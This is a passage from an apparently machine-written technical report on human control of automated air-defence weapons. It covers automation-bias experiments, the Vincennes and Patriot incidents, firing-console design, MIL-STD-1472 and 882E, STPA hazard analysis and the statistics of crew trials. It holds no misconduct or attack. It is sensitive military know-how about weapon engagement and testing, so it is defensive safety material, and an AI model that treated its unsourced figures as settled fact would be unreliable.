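| Distrustful | 95% | 40% | 1 | 4 | about 790 | about 410 |

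The over-reliant operator does the least harm in the war zone and by far the most under the airline route. This agrees with the threshold rule, because the one-in-three chance that an alert is true is far above the war zone's 1 per cent threshold and far below the airline route's 86 per cent. So reducing over-reliance is worthwhile only if the crew doesn't start rejecting too many real threats.

### The nine-country survey and the West Point study

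Most of the older experiments used students or pilots and did not involve weapons. Horowitz and Kahn came closer to the subject in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults. The samples represented adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and urban adults in China and Russia.

Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft that had some of these features obscured, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After each answer, most received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The adviser was described as either extensively tested or still being tested, and the recommendation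 was right or wrong at random. In some rounds there was no recommendation.

People who knew least about AI leaned slightly towards rejecting its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, a tendency known as automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Overall, people were also more likely to change their answers when the survey described the adviser as well tested. Only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the sample included few real experts.

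For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They counted automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all easier rounds with AI advice, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public.

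Those percentages look low partly because they include rounds in which the AI was right. In rounds where it was wrong, 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public would follow its advice, according to a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge they can't prove this.

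Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to defend their answer against advice. The difference remained after the model adjusted for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. All the cadets were at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries and took the survey three years earlier.

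Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. The younger public sample hardly reacted to that description. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system is generally sensible, but in this experiment the description had no connection to whether the advice was right. A crew that behaves the same way will be well calibrated only if the people who describe the system to them have tested it properly and report the results honestly.

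The study also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, which would make rejecting good advice far more common than accepting bad advice. These figures probably exaggerate the problem. The cadets' figure is a share of 516 rounds, which is about the total number of easy rounds they would have had with AI advice. Around half of those, or 258, should have come with correct advice, and the study counts 229 of them as aversion. Since most cadets could do the task, the AI must have agreed with their answer in many of these rounds, giving them no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer for reasons other than distrust, but counting these agreements as aversion seems to be a bigger problem.

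### Choosing a number for a real crew

The experiments give very different estimates of how often people resist a machine's mistakes:

| Experiment | Participants | Mistake by the machine | Share who resisted or noticed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosier and colleagues, 1992 | Pilots | Advice to shut down the wrong engine | 25% |
| Skitka | Students | Wrong instruction | 35% |
| Skitka | Students | Event not announced | 59% |
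| Kahn and colleagues | Public, 25 or younger | Wrong identification | about 82% |
| Kahn and colleagues | West Point cadets | Wrong identification | about 92% |

The last two figures are too high because they include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no correct answer to give up. Still, the range is wide enough to change whether a weapon is judged acceptable. With 20 false alerts, a crew that resists 25 per cent of them fires on about 15 harmless aircraft, and one that resists 92 per cent fires on fewer than two.

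The survey participants answered before they saw the advice and had no other task, whereas the students in Skitka's experiment saw the computer's instruction while trying to keep a marker on a moving target. Those differences probably account for much of the gap, though no single experiment here compared the two conditions directly. A crew whose screen shows a red "hostile" symbol from the start is closer to Skitka's students than to the cadets. An assessor with no better evidence should therefore start with an estimate near 30 per cent and require the manufacturer to prove that a particular crew does better.

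Even that could be optimistic, because the aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, so its users were regularly reminded that it was fallible. A real classifier may go weeks without a visible mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's finding that people make significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

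A better classifier can therefore leave friendly aircraft hardly any safer if the crew becomes less vigilant. If engineers cut the battery's false-alert rate from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, the number of false alerts falls from 20 to about 5. But if the crew then catches only 30 per cent of them instead of 80 per cent, it lets through about 3.5, compared with 4 before. The example assumes a large drop in vigilance, but measuring only the classifier's performance would not reveal it.

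Over-reliance could be higher or lower in combat than in these experiments, where nobody risked death by rejecting an alert. A crew that believes it is under attack, as the one that shot down the Tornado did, may accept a doubtful label because rejecting it could get them killed if the machine is right. But soldiers who know that friendly jets are overhead may check more carefully than students earning course credit.

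Laboratory sessions also leave out fatigue from months of watches, enemy deception, and pressure from commanders. Deferring to the system under such pressure may not be a bias. If the standing procedure is to trust the system, an operator who accepts a wrong label is following orders, and Kahn and colleagues point out that the fault then lies with the organisation. The survey experiment also couldn't measure errors of omission. It never tested whether people would notice something the AI hadn't flagged, as a ship's crew must when the computer misses a real missile.

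### Why a second check adds less than it seems

Programme staff who worry about over-reliance will probably consider adding a second operator. If each operator catches 80 per cent of false alerts, the first will miss 4 out of 20, and the second will miss 0.8 of those 4 on average. This calculation is correct only if the two operators' errors are independent.

Two operators who look at the same radar data usually miss the same false alerts. Suppose that 3 of 20 false alerts are jets whose tracks look exactly like a missile's. The first operator catches 16 of the other 17, or 80 per cent of the total. A second operator who is just as good will probably catch the one he missed but can't recognise the three lookalikes. About three wrongful engagements remain, almost four times the 0.8 expected if the second operator caught 80 per cent of the first one's misses.

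In their study of crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person teams were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation didn't announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training aimed at automation bias reduced how often participants followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

The same applies to a second computer. If two classifiers use the same radar returns, their agreement is weak evidence, like the second battery's report of a missile before the F/A-18 was shot down. A check adds much more if it uses a different source, such as the day's flight plans. If comparing alerts with those plans catches 80 per cent of the false ones, including lookalikes, it reduces the first operator's 4 to about 0.8. Flight plans can be out of date, and a jet returning early with a damaged radio won't match its entry. Calling the airfield to ask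 what is due to land takes longer, but the answer doesn't depend on the battery's radar.

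## Designing displays and controls that show who is in control

A crew can catch a machine's mistake only if the console shows evidence of it in a form the crew can use within seconds. The crew also needs to know what the weapon is about to do. An operator who approves or vetoes launches needs five things from the screen, each of which prevents a different mistake.

| What the screen should show | Example | Mistake if it is missing |
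|---|---|---|
| The current mode | "Fires unless you stop it" | The operator waits for a request that never comes |
| The next action and its time | "Launches in 9 seconds" | The operator is still checking when the missile leaves |
| The evidence for a classification | Height, course and IFF reply, and who or what applied the label | The operator approves a label without judging the track |
| The uncertainty | "About one in three alerts like this is real" | The operator treats a guess as a fact |
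| The effect of a stop command | "Launcher 1 stopped, launcher 2 not answering" | The operator thinks the weapon is safe and turns to something else |

The mode line should state what the system will do if the operator does nothing, because "AUTO" means little to someone who has just woken up for a night watch. The countdown should end at the last moment the operator can still veto the launch, which may be a second or two before the launch itself.

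Designers can easily get the last item wrong. If a button lights up because someone pressed it, the light shows only that the button works. If nothing lights up, a worried operator will press again, and on a console where the same button turns the hold on and off, the second press turns the hold off and leaves the weapon free to fire.

### Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks many aircraft at once, recorded the data it received. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), could therefore compare this data with what the crew believed.

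The airliner took off 27 minutes late, at 10:17 local time, from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military and civilian aircraft shared. Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of its two main guns soon jammed, and the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, throwing books and loose equipment around the combat information centre. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the Fourth of July weekend.

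About three minutes after take-off, the identification supervisor announced an IFF reply in Mode II, which military aircraft use, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner was sending only a Mode III code, which any aircraft can send. The investigators thought the military reply could have come from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The selection marker on his screen followed the airliner. But the range gate, which set the distance from which his equipment read replies, stayed at the airfield until somebody moved it by hand, so he was probably looking at a genuine reply from another aircraft.

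Another operator then tagged the track "F-14" on the large screens that the captain and his senior officers shared. The tag did not show how much evidence supported it. It rested on a single reply, and when a crew member challenged the aircraft again, only Mode III came back. One officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand to acknowledge it.

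Altitude was one of the best remaining clues, because an attacking aircraft is more likely to be descending. According to the ship's tapes, the airliner climbed the whole way. It was at about 11,000 feet when it was 15 nautical miles from the ship, and at 12,950 feet when the ship fired its first missile at a range of 10 nautical miles. But while the airliner covered those 5 miles, the tactical information coordinator, whose job included passing track data to the command team, reported over the internal voice circuit that it was descending. The officer advising Rogers on air threats repeated this to him without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

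The large screens couldn't show altitude in real time. The individual consoles showed it as a number, so anyone who wanted to know whether it was rising or falling had to remember an earlier number and compare. The airliner was climbing at roughly 1,700 feet a minute, so two glances ten seconds apart would have shown a five-digit figure go up by about 300.

This made the mistake easier, but it doesn't fully explain it, because a coordinator who read the number even once a mile would have seen it rise. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people unconsciously distort the evidence to fit what they are sure is happening. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking. Fogarty also thought that the coordinator might have read out ranges, which were falling, and that others heard them as altitudes. Three other people on watch supported the coordinator, though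 it isn't clear that they reached that conclusion independently. The crew's memories are also a poor guide. Several later recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the aircraft passed through 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably had not settled the decision, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the final report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal.

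The Aegis data were largely correct, and Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on them alone. The shootdown was therefore a case of poor display and expectation, not of overtrust in a machine. The officers gave one another's spoken reports too much weight relative to the numbers. People made the decision to fire, and it was clear who had authority, since the captain turned the firing key himself.

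Aegis held data consistent with an airliner, but the crew had to interpret them, and they first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". Crowe noted that nobody had ever claimed Aegis could identify types of aircraft. The Navy's record therefore doesn't support Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's claim that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner.

### The track number that changed

Vincennes and the frigate Sides detected the airliner almost simultaneously, and each ship gave it a track number, which on Vincennes was 4474. After the data link between the ships matched the two tracks, the airliner's number became 4131 on both.

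In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Dotterway (1992) argued that this change caused the false reports of a descent. Her account draws on interviews with Rogers. The Aegis system changed the number automatically, without alerting anyone. Another ship then happened to give 4474 to an American A-6 attack jet that was descending more than 100 miles away. When the airliner was about 20 miles off, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number instead of selecting the symbol on the screen, read the A-6's data, and reported a fast aircraft coming down from 12,000 feet.

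The ship's tapes support part of this. In the minute when the airliner reached 20 miles, someone at one console called up track 4474 for five seconds. That track was 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. But the explanation depends on the memory of the officer who gave the order to fire, and one five-second look doesn't explain why a coordinator kept reporting a descent for the next half minute or so. Fogarty found that no other aircraft shared the number 4131 during the engagement, but this doesn't rule out Dotterway's theory, which concerns the reuse of 4474.

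A designer should fix the numbering even if Dotterway is wrong. People in a combat information centre refer to aircraft by number, so if a number changes silently, someone will sooner or later ask about the wrong aircraft. The screen could show "4131, was 4474" for several minutes, and the system could refuse to reuse a number until people have had time to forget it. But each ship has a limited block of numbers, so a long delay could leave a busy ship short. The screen could also show the distance in large figures beside any track that someone looks up by number. This has no drawback, and "110 miles" would have stopped most people from confusing an A-6 with an aircraft 20 miles away.

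### What the Navy changed and what it measured

Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF gate follow the selected track. Crowe also wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending" and to separate crucial information from the rest. The Navy began a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, to find out why experienced officers make such mistakes.

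In simulations, other experienced teams made the same kinds of error as the Vincennes crew. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of new information. This is good evidence against blaming the shootdown on one weak crew.

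Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why a single altitude reading helps so little. Officers generally see an aircraft above 20,000 feet as harmless and one below 10,000 feet as more of a threat, but many aircraft fly in between, where altitude alone doesn't show whether they are a threat. The airliner was in that range when Rogers fired. About twelve variables bear on whether an aircraft is a threat, and nobody watching several aircraft at once can remember how all these variables have been changing.

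The researchers therefore built a prototype that displayed information the officers would otherwise have had to remember. An arrow beside each track's altitude showed whether it was climbing, level or descending. A side-on plot showed the track's height and distance over time, and the ranges at which it could hit the ship and the ship could hit it. Each alert showed how old it was. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of the track, and the assumptions needed to accept that assessment. For an aircraft labelled as a threat, one assumption might be that it was carrying a weapon, which a friendly jet could fly over and check.

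Eight expert teams tested an earlier version of the prototype. Each team worked through two crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios with the prototype beside its normal displays and two with the normal displays alone. Morrison and colleagues found that teams using the prototype sent significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified significantly more of the critical contacts early, and took significantly more defensive actions against imminent threats. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers looking at the prototype 66 per cent of the time.

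These results are encouraging, but they don't show that an altitude arrow would have saved Flight 655. The researchers lacked the resources to measure the effect of each panel separately. Also, a display that prompts more defensive action against real threats could still lead to more shots at harmless aircraft. After the test, the designers dropped a panel of coloured squares that showed how well a track fitted the template for a known threat, because the officers disliked it and didn't use it as intended.

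### Showing status or recommending an action

The Navy's designers decided that the prototype should present data clearly and leave as much of the decision as possible to the officers. Crocoll and Coury's 1990 air-defence experiment supports that choice, because a wrong recommendation did more damage than wrong status information. Someone who reads "hostile, engage" only has to agree, but someone who reads "climbing, civilian code, inside an airway" still has to work out what it means and may notice that one item doesn't fit.

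The Vincennes incident does not fit this view well. The crew had status displays but no machine recommendation about the airliner, and under pressure they relied on the recommendation of a colleague who was shouting. A computer that compared the track with a few simple patterns and displayed "consistent with an airliner" might have supported the officer who said "possible COMAIR". A machine recommendation is most useful when it contradicts a crew that has already made up its mind, but it is also most dangerous when the crew has not formed its own judgment.

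The choice of display also depends on how much time the crew has. The crew in the earlier example, with 55 seconds to judge a slow missile, can work from status information, but a crew with 11 seconds will have trouble doing so. A sensible compromise is to show only status for aircraft, where a mistaken shot is the main danger, and add a recommendation for fast missiles. The computer can still mistake an aircraft for a missile, as it did with the Tornado, so the console should always show height, speed and IFF reply beside the recommendation.

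### Confidence and explanations

An operator who knows only that a classifier is usually right can't tell which of its labels to doubt. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a remedy on 30 instructor pilots, who flew simulated approaches with an aid that advised them on handling ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence as it changed. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse their first response if it wasn't working.

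The number shown beside an alert should be the probability that the alert is true. Only about a third of the alerts in the earlier example were true, so showing the classifier's overall accuracy of "98%" beside each one would badly mislead the operator. The probability also changes with the share of hostile aircraft in the area, even when the classifier stays the same. Designers should estimate it from the record of past alerts in similar conditions, and the screen should show "unknown" where there is no such record. An enemy who imitates an airliner will also cause a classifier to give a wrong identification with high confidence.

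Explanations carry a different risk, that of making operators trust a machine more than it deserves. In Dzindolet's experiment, described earlier, learning why an aid might fail had this effect. A list of reasons why a track is hostile could do the same, since the computer could find three or four for almost any track heading for the ship. The Navy prototype's list of evidence against the assessment is more promising because it gives the operator grounds to disagree. Its designers meant it to counter the habit of looking only for confirmation, but nobody measured whether it did. The list also depends on honest programming, because if the computer shows only contrary evidence that it has already discounted, the case for the track being an airliner will look weak every time.

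### Judging first, and confirming afterwards

Another way to keep people from copying the machine is to hide its answer until they have given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think?*, had about 200 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Participants over-relied on the AI less when they were made to think before accepting its advice, in some cases by deciding first, than when they were only shown explanations. They tended to dislike the designs that worked best, which suggests that a tired crew would look for a way around them.

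Findings about meals may not apply to missiles, and judging first takes seconds that a crew may not have. It can also make an early mistake harder to correct. The Vincennes crew made their own judgement and identified the aircraft as an F-14 within about three minutes, but contrary data kept arriving for about four more. An operator who judges first should have to judge again if the track's behaviour changes, for example when an aircraft thought to be attacking has climbed for another minute.

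Confirmation steps are easy to add, but they are little protection if people can complete them without checking the target. Vincennes had several such steps. The air-threat officer asked the regional commander, who was aboard another ship, whether he agreed with engaging the aircraft. The commander told the ship to warn it first and then concurred, but he had no usable live data to check what it was. In the last minute, the missile supervisor asked for the order to be repeated, got confirmation and pressed "firing authorize", and the captain turned a key. These steps established that people meant to fire, but none required anyone to check the aircraft's altitude.

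Repetition weakens confirmation steps. A crew that confirms 50 simulated launches in a week of drills, without ever having a reason to cancel, will learn to press the engage and confirm buttons in one movement. A better step requires an answer that the operator can get only from the evidence. For example, the operator might have to select "climbing", "level" or "descending", and the engage button would stay locked unless the answer matched the track. This takes two or three seconds, so it suits aircraft better than missiles. It should also be rare, since a crew that answers it 50 times a week will start copying the arrow on the display.

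### What MIL-STD-1472 requires

MIL-STD-1472, *Human Engineering*, is the Pentagon's general standard for designing equipment around people. Its requirements range from seat height to menu layout, and several long-standing ones apply directly to a firing console.

It requires displays to give information that operators can use without calculating or converting anything. An altitude figure alone doesn't meet this requirement if the operator needs to know whether the aircraft is descending. It also limits displays to the information people need for their decisions and actions, which is close to Crowe's complaint about the Aegis screens. A display failure must be immediately apparent, so a frozen picture of the sky must not look like a live one.

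The most useful rule for the stop control is that indicator lights must show how the equipment has responded, not merely the switch's position. The standard also forbids using the absence of a signal to mean "ready" or "complete", so a launcher must report that it has stopped rather than just leave the screen blank. Critical controls need protection against accidental operation, and the computer must request acknowledgement before carrying out a critical entry.

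That last requirement shows the limits of a checklist, because a console complies even if operators click through its "Are you sure?" box by reflex. The standard doesn't set a time within which a crew must understand a display. A contract can also change or omit parts of the standard, so an assessor should find out which revision the contract names and which requirements the programme has waived.

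### One prompt, before and after

Suppose a ship is in semi-automatic mode and an unidentified aircraft is 22 nautical miles away, closing at 6.5 miles a minute. The captain wants to fire, if at all, before it is within 10 miles. A poor console might show this in red:

```
TRACK 2217   HOSTILE   9400
ENGAGE?      YES / NO
```

The operator can't tell what will happen if nobody answers, how long there is to decide, or whether 9,400 feet is higher or lower than a minute ago. "Hostile" could be the computer's conclusion or a colleague's guess. "No" might mean "hold fire" or just "close this box". A redesigned prompt uses data that the ship already has:

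```
TRACK 2217 (was 2031)     22 miles away

Will not fire unless you press ENGAGE.
Time left to decide: 1 min 50 s

9,400 ft   CLIMBING for 4 min
Label "hostile": set by operator 3, from one IFF reply, not repeated
For:          heading for ship, no answer to 3 radio calls
Against:      climbing, civilian IFF code, inside airway
Not checked:  today's airline departures
Confidence:   unknown, too few similar tracks

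HOLD FIRE     CHECK DEPARTURES     ENGAGE 2217
```

When the operator presses "hold fire", the button shows "sent" until every launcher has reported back, then changes to "all launchers holding". If a launcher hasn't reported back within a second, an alarm sounds and the screen shows which launcher it is and which switch cuts its power. Pressing the button again does nothing, and a separate control releases the hold.

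The new prompt has about 80 words, which would take most people around 20 seconds to read. That is acceptable when the operator has nearly two minutes, but it would be useless against a missile that leaves only 11 seconds. For a missile, the screen should show only the mode, the countdown, the height and speed, and the hold-fire button.

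## Testing the crew and the weapon together

A prompt that looks clear on paper can still mislead a tired crew, so testers have to try it with real operators and the weapon's real software. It is easier to have engineers check that the computer meets its specification and instructors check separately that operators carry out orders correctly, but the arrangement that killed a Navy pilot on 2 April 2003 could have passed both checks. A battery in automatic mode is supposed to fire at a missile track once a launcher is ready, and operators are supposed to ready a launcher when ordered to.

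Separate tests can also miss failures to fire. In the last days of the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud that hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. *Machine Failing* explains that the computer tracked targets less precisely the longer it ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. A test on a freshly started computer would not have revealed the error. The tests that Directive 3000.09 requires therefore have to include the crew, operating the weapon as crews do in practice.

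### How much authority the software has

Hazard analysis comes before any trial, because it tells the testers where to look. The Pentagon's standard for it is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). For most hazards, analysts combine the severity of an accident with its probability. The standard treats software differently, because nobody can estimate the failure rate of a new software function from historical data. It replaces probability with the amount of authority the software has, in five control categories:

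1. Autonomous software controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can reliably detect and stop a mistake in time.
2. Semi-autonomous software controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for independent safeguards to work. This category also includes displays that an operator must act on immediately to prevent an accident.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant software issues commands that somebody or something else has to complete, with independent safeguards against each hazard.
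4. Influential software informs the operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting on it.
5. The last category has no effect on safety.

The category and the severity together give an index from 1 to 5, which sets the minimum work. A wrongful launch can kill someone, so its severity is "catastrophic", the highest level. The launch command then comes out as follows:

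| When the software commands a launch | Category | Index | Minimum work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode, no time to stop a wrongful shot | 1 | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code, and test safety in depth |
| Automatic mode, with time and an independent way to stop it | 2 | 1 | The same |
| Semi-automatic mode, operator has independent evidence | 3 | 2 | The same, but without analysing the code |
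| Semi-automatic mode, operator sees only the computer's label | Arguably 2 | 1 | The same as for automatic mode |

Category 3 assumes redundant sources of information, so the operator's consent alone doesn't justify it. An operator who has only a red "hostile" symbol to go on can't catch the software's mistake. A manufacturer could still cite the operator's consent to claim category 3 and avoid the code analysis, so an assessor should check what the operator can see before accepting the category. A weapon that can switch between the modes needs the more demanding treatment in any case, because the same launch software runs in both.

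The Department of Defense standard doesn't stop a programme from skipping the work. But if a programme skips tasks at index 1, its manager must record the risk as high and either pay for the tasks or prepare a formal risk assessment so that someone can accept the risk. The standard also advises against relying on procedures and training alone where an accident could kill. Under that advice, telling crews to be careful is not a sufficient response to a confusing mode switch.

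AI fits this scheme badly. The control categories still work, because they depend on what the software is allowed to do, not how it does it. But analysing the code is less useful for a neural network, whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers it learned in training. A 2023 briefing to the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) noted that the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a Pentagon working group had found 62 gaps in the standard and might recommend a new edition. The current version appears to be a light revision from September 2023, which GlobalSpec's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023) lists as active.

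### Deriving tests from one command

The control category determines how thoroughly a programme should look for problems, but doesn't identify what those problems might be. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is better for identifying them. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller gets. They consider how each command could be unsafe, then work out how each unsafe case might come about.

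The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the four possibilities to check. A command can cause harm if nobody gives it, if somebody does give it, if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. Applied to the "hold fire" command of an invented battery, they produce this list:

| Unsafe case | How it could come about | Trial that would expose it |
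|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it as the computer prepares to fire at a friendly jet | The operator thinks the battery is in semi-automatic mode | Change the mode without telling the crew |
| The operator gives it during a real missile attack | The operator takes the missile for another false alert | Mix real threats with false ones |
| It comes too late | The countdown runs to the launch, but the button stops working two seconds earlier | Give the operator a reason to stop with four seconds left |
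| It ends too soon | Restarting the console clears the hold | Restart the console during a hold |
| It lasts too long | The next shift doesn't know about the hold | Change shifts during a hold, then simulate a missile |

The first case is a mode error with no broken parts, so an engineer who looked only for parts that could fail would leave it off the list. Each case also gives the designer a rule to build in, such as "restarting a console must not clear a hold".

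The guidebook describes a 2023 experiment by Bowers and Thomas in which a team applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network, after its mandatory safety reviews but before its flight tests. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that the reviews had missed, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. Some handovers between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make a handover safe might not have been safe. This is one case, and nobody can know how many of the issues would have caused an accident.

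The Department of Defense guidebook acknowledges that STPA's results depend heavily on the analysts' skill and that the method doesn't produce probabilities. An assessor who needs to know how often a crew will miss a mode change therefore has to run a trial.

### Planting errors in front of a real crew

In a good trial, an ordinary crew works at its own consoles with recorded or simulated air traffic, and the launch circuit is physically disconnected. The testers plant errors and watch what happens, because a real error may take months to turn up and they can plant ten in a day.

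The simplest error to plant is a false track, such as a descending friendly jet labelled "missile". The crew should be able to check the jet's height, speed and flight plan. A silent sensor fault is harder to spot. Testers might set the IFF receiver to discard every reply while its status light stays green. No single aircraft looks wrong, so the crew has to notice that all the flights that replied yesterday have stopped replying. An officer outside the room can create an unannounced mode change by switching the battery to automatic, and the testers see whether anyone notices before the next track appears.

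Testers should record which data the operators opened, how long they took and what they did. The tests also need to include real threats, so that a crew can't score well by refusing to fire at anything.

The right trial depends on the mode. For weapons with a human in the loop, the guidebook recommends testing mainly whether the interface lets people make informed decisions. With a human on the loop, it recommends testing whether the system detects anomalies and alerts people, and how well they respond. This is sensible, but a programme that tested only responses to alerts would miss the silent IFF fault. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, fills this gap. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and how well they can predict what the system will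 do, including when it leaves its expected performance range.

Some scenarios should also depart from the script. Hawley, who worked with Patriot for 35 years, reported in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested upgrades to the system's software, particularly when events went off-script and operators met situations they had never seen or trained for. He doesn't say how often, but his account suggests that a crew's success in a scripted test is weak evidence of how it will perform outside the script. He also says that operational tests between the Gulf War and 2003 had produced some of the same kinds of incident, and that the Army hadn't acted on them.

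A person who invents unscripted events will eventually run out of ideas. The guidebook suggests software that automatically varies the weather, the sensor noise and the behaviour of other aircraft, and software that searches for conditions in which a small change alters the machine's output. Engineers can run thousands of these variations overnight without a crew, then use the crew's limited time to test the worst ones. The crew will probably score lower on these than on everyday errors, so the testers should report the two scores separately.

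### What a clean record proves

Suppose each trial consists of one friendly aircraft flying past the battery, and the crew and computer complete n trials without a wrongful engagement. If the true rate of wrongful engagements is p, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is about 3/n. A clean record in 300 trials therefore supports only the claim that the rate is below 1 per cent, and it would take 3,000 clean trials to support a bound of 0.1 per cent.

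At 20 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 150 days, but the result is still not very reassuring. If each of the 41,000 coalition flights in the first month of the 2003 war had flown past such a battery once, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would have meant 41 wrongful engagements. To support a rate below one in 41,000, testers would need about 123,000 clean trials, or nearly 17 years of testing at the same pace.

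Planting classifier errors in crew trials reduces the number of trials needed. Engineers can measure the classifier's error rate separately on many recorded tracks, so the crew trials only have to show what share of its errors the crew catches. If the classifier wrongly selects one friendly flight in 1,000 and the crew catches 85 per cent of those errors, the combined error rate is 0.001 × 0.15, or 1.5 in 10,000. Without planted errors, it would take 20,000 error-free trials of the crew and classifier together to support that figure.

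If a crew catches 34 of 40 planted errors, its measured catch rate is 85 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 71 to 93 per cent. Over 41,000 flights, there would be about 12 wrongful engagements at the low end of that interval and about 3 at the high end. Catching 340 of 400 would narrow the interval to about 81 to 88 per cent, so a test with ten times as many planted errors would still leave it about a third as wide.

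This also affects pass marks, such as the 95 out of 100 proposed earlier for false labels. A crew that scores exactly 95 has an interval of about 89 to 98 per cent, so its true rate could easily be below the mark. A crew would have to score 100 out of 100 for the whole interval to lie above 95 per cent.

All these figures assume that the trials are independent, which they rarely are. If five crews face eight planted errors each and one crew is badly trained, its misses will cluster. Even a modest correlation of 0.2 between results from the same crew makes the 40 trials equivalent to only about 17 independent ones, and the interval widens to roughly 62 to 95 per cent. Running one scenario 300 times with the same crew gives much less information than 300 independent trials, because the crew knows the answer after the first few runs.

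The shortcut also assumes that planted errors resemble real ones, and it covers only accidents that begin with a wrong label. It leaves out those that begin with a misunderstood order or a hold that disappears after a restart. Testers have to find those through hazard analysis and by watching crews work.

### Crews who know a fault is coming

Crews usually do better in a trial than they would on watch. They arrive rested, know that someone is observing them, and expect faults. With ten planted errors in four hours, they often find one when they check a track, so they don't have time to become complacent as they would on an ordinary watch.

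Trials can also let crews predict the threat. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined the Navy's tests of Aegis and published its findings three weeks after Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner. *Machine Failing* recounts that threats could come only from a predictable area, and that crews saw other aircraft leave just before a test event. Crews could therefore work out roughly what the threat would be, and where and when it would come. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight is unlikely to explain their criticism. They also found differences between the version of Aegis the Navy tested on land and the version it put on ships.

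A crew may catch fewer errors on a quiet night than in a trial, and nobody can say exactly how much to deduct from its trial score to allow for this. If a crew caught 85 per cent of errors in a trial but only 50 per cent on a quiet night, it would let through 10 of 20 false alerts instead of the 3 expected from its trial score.

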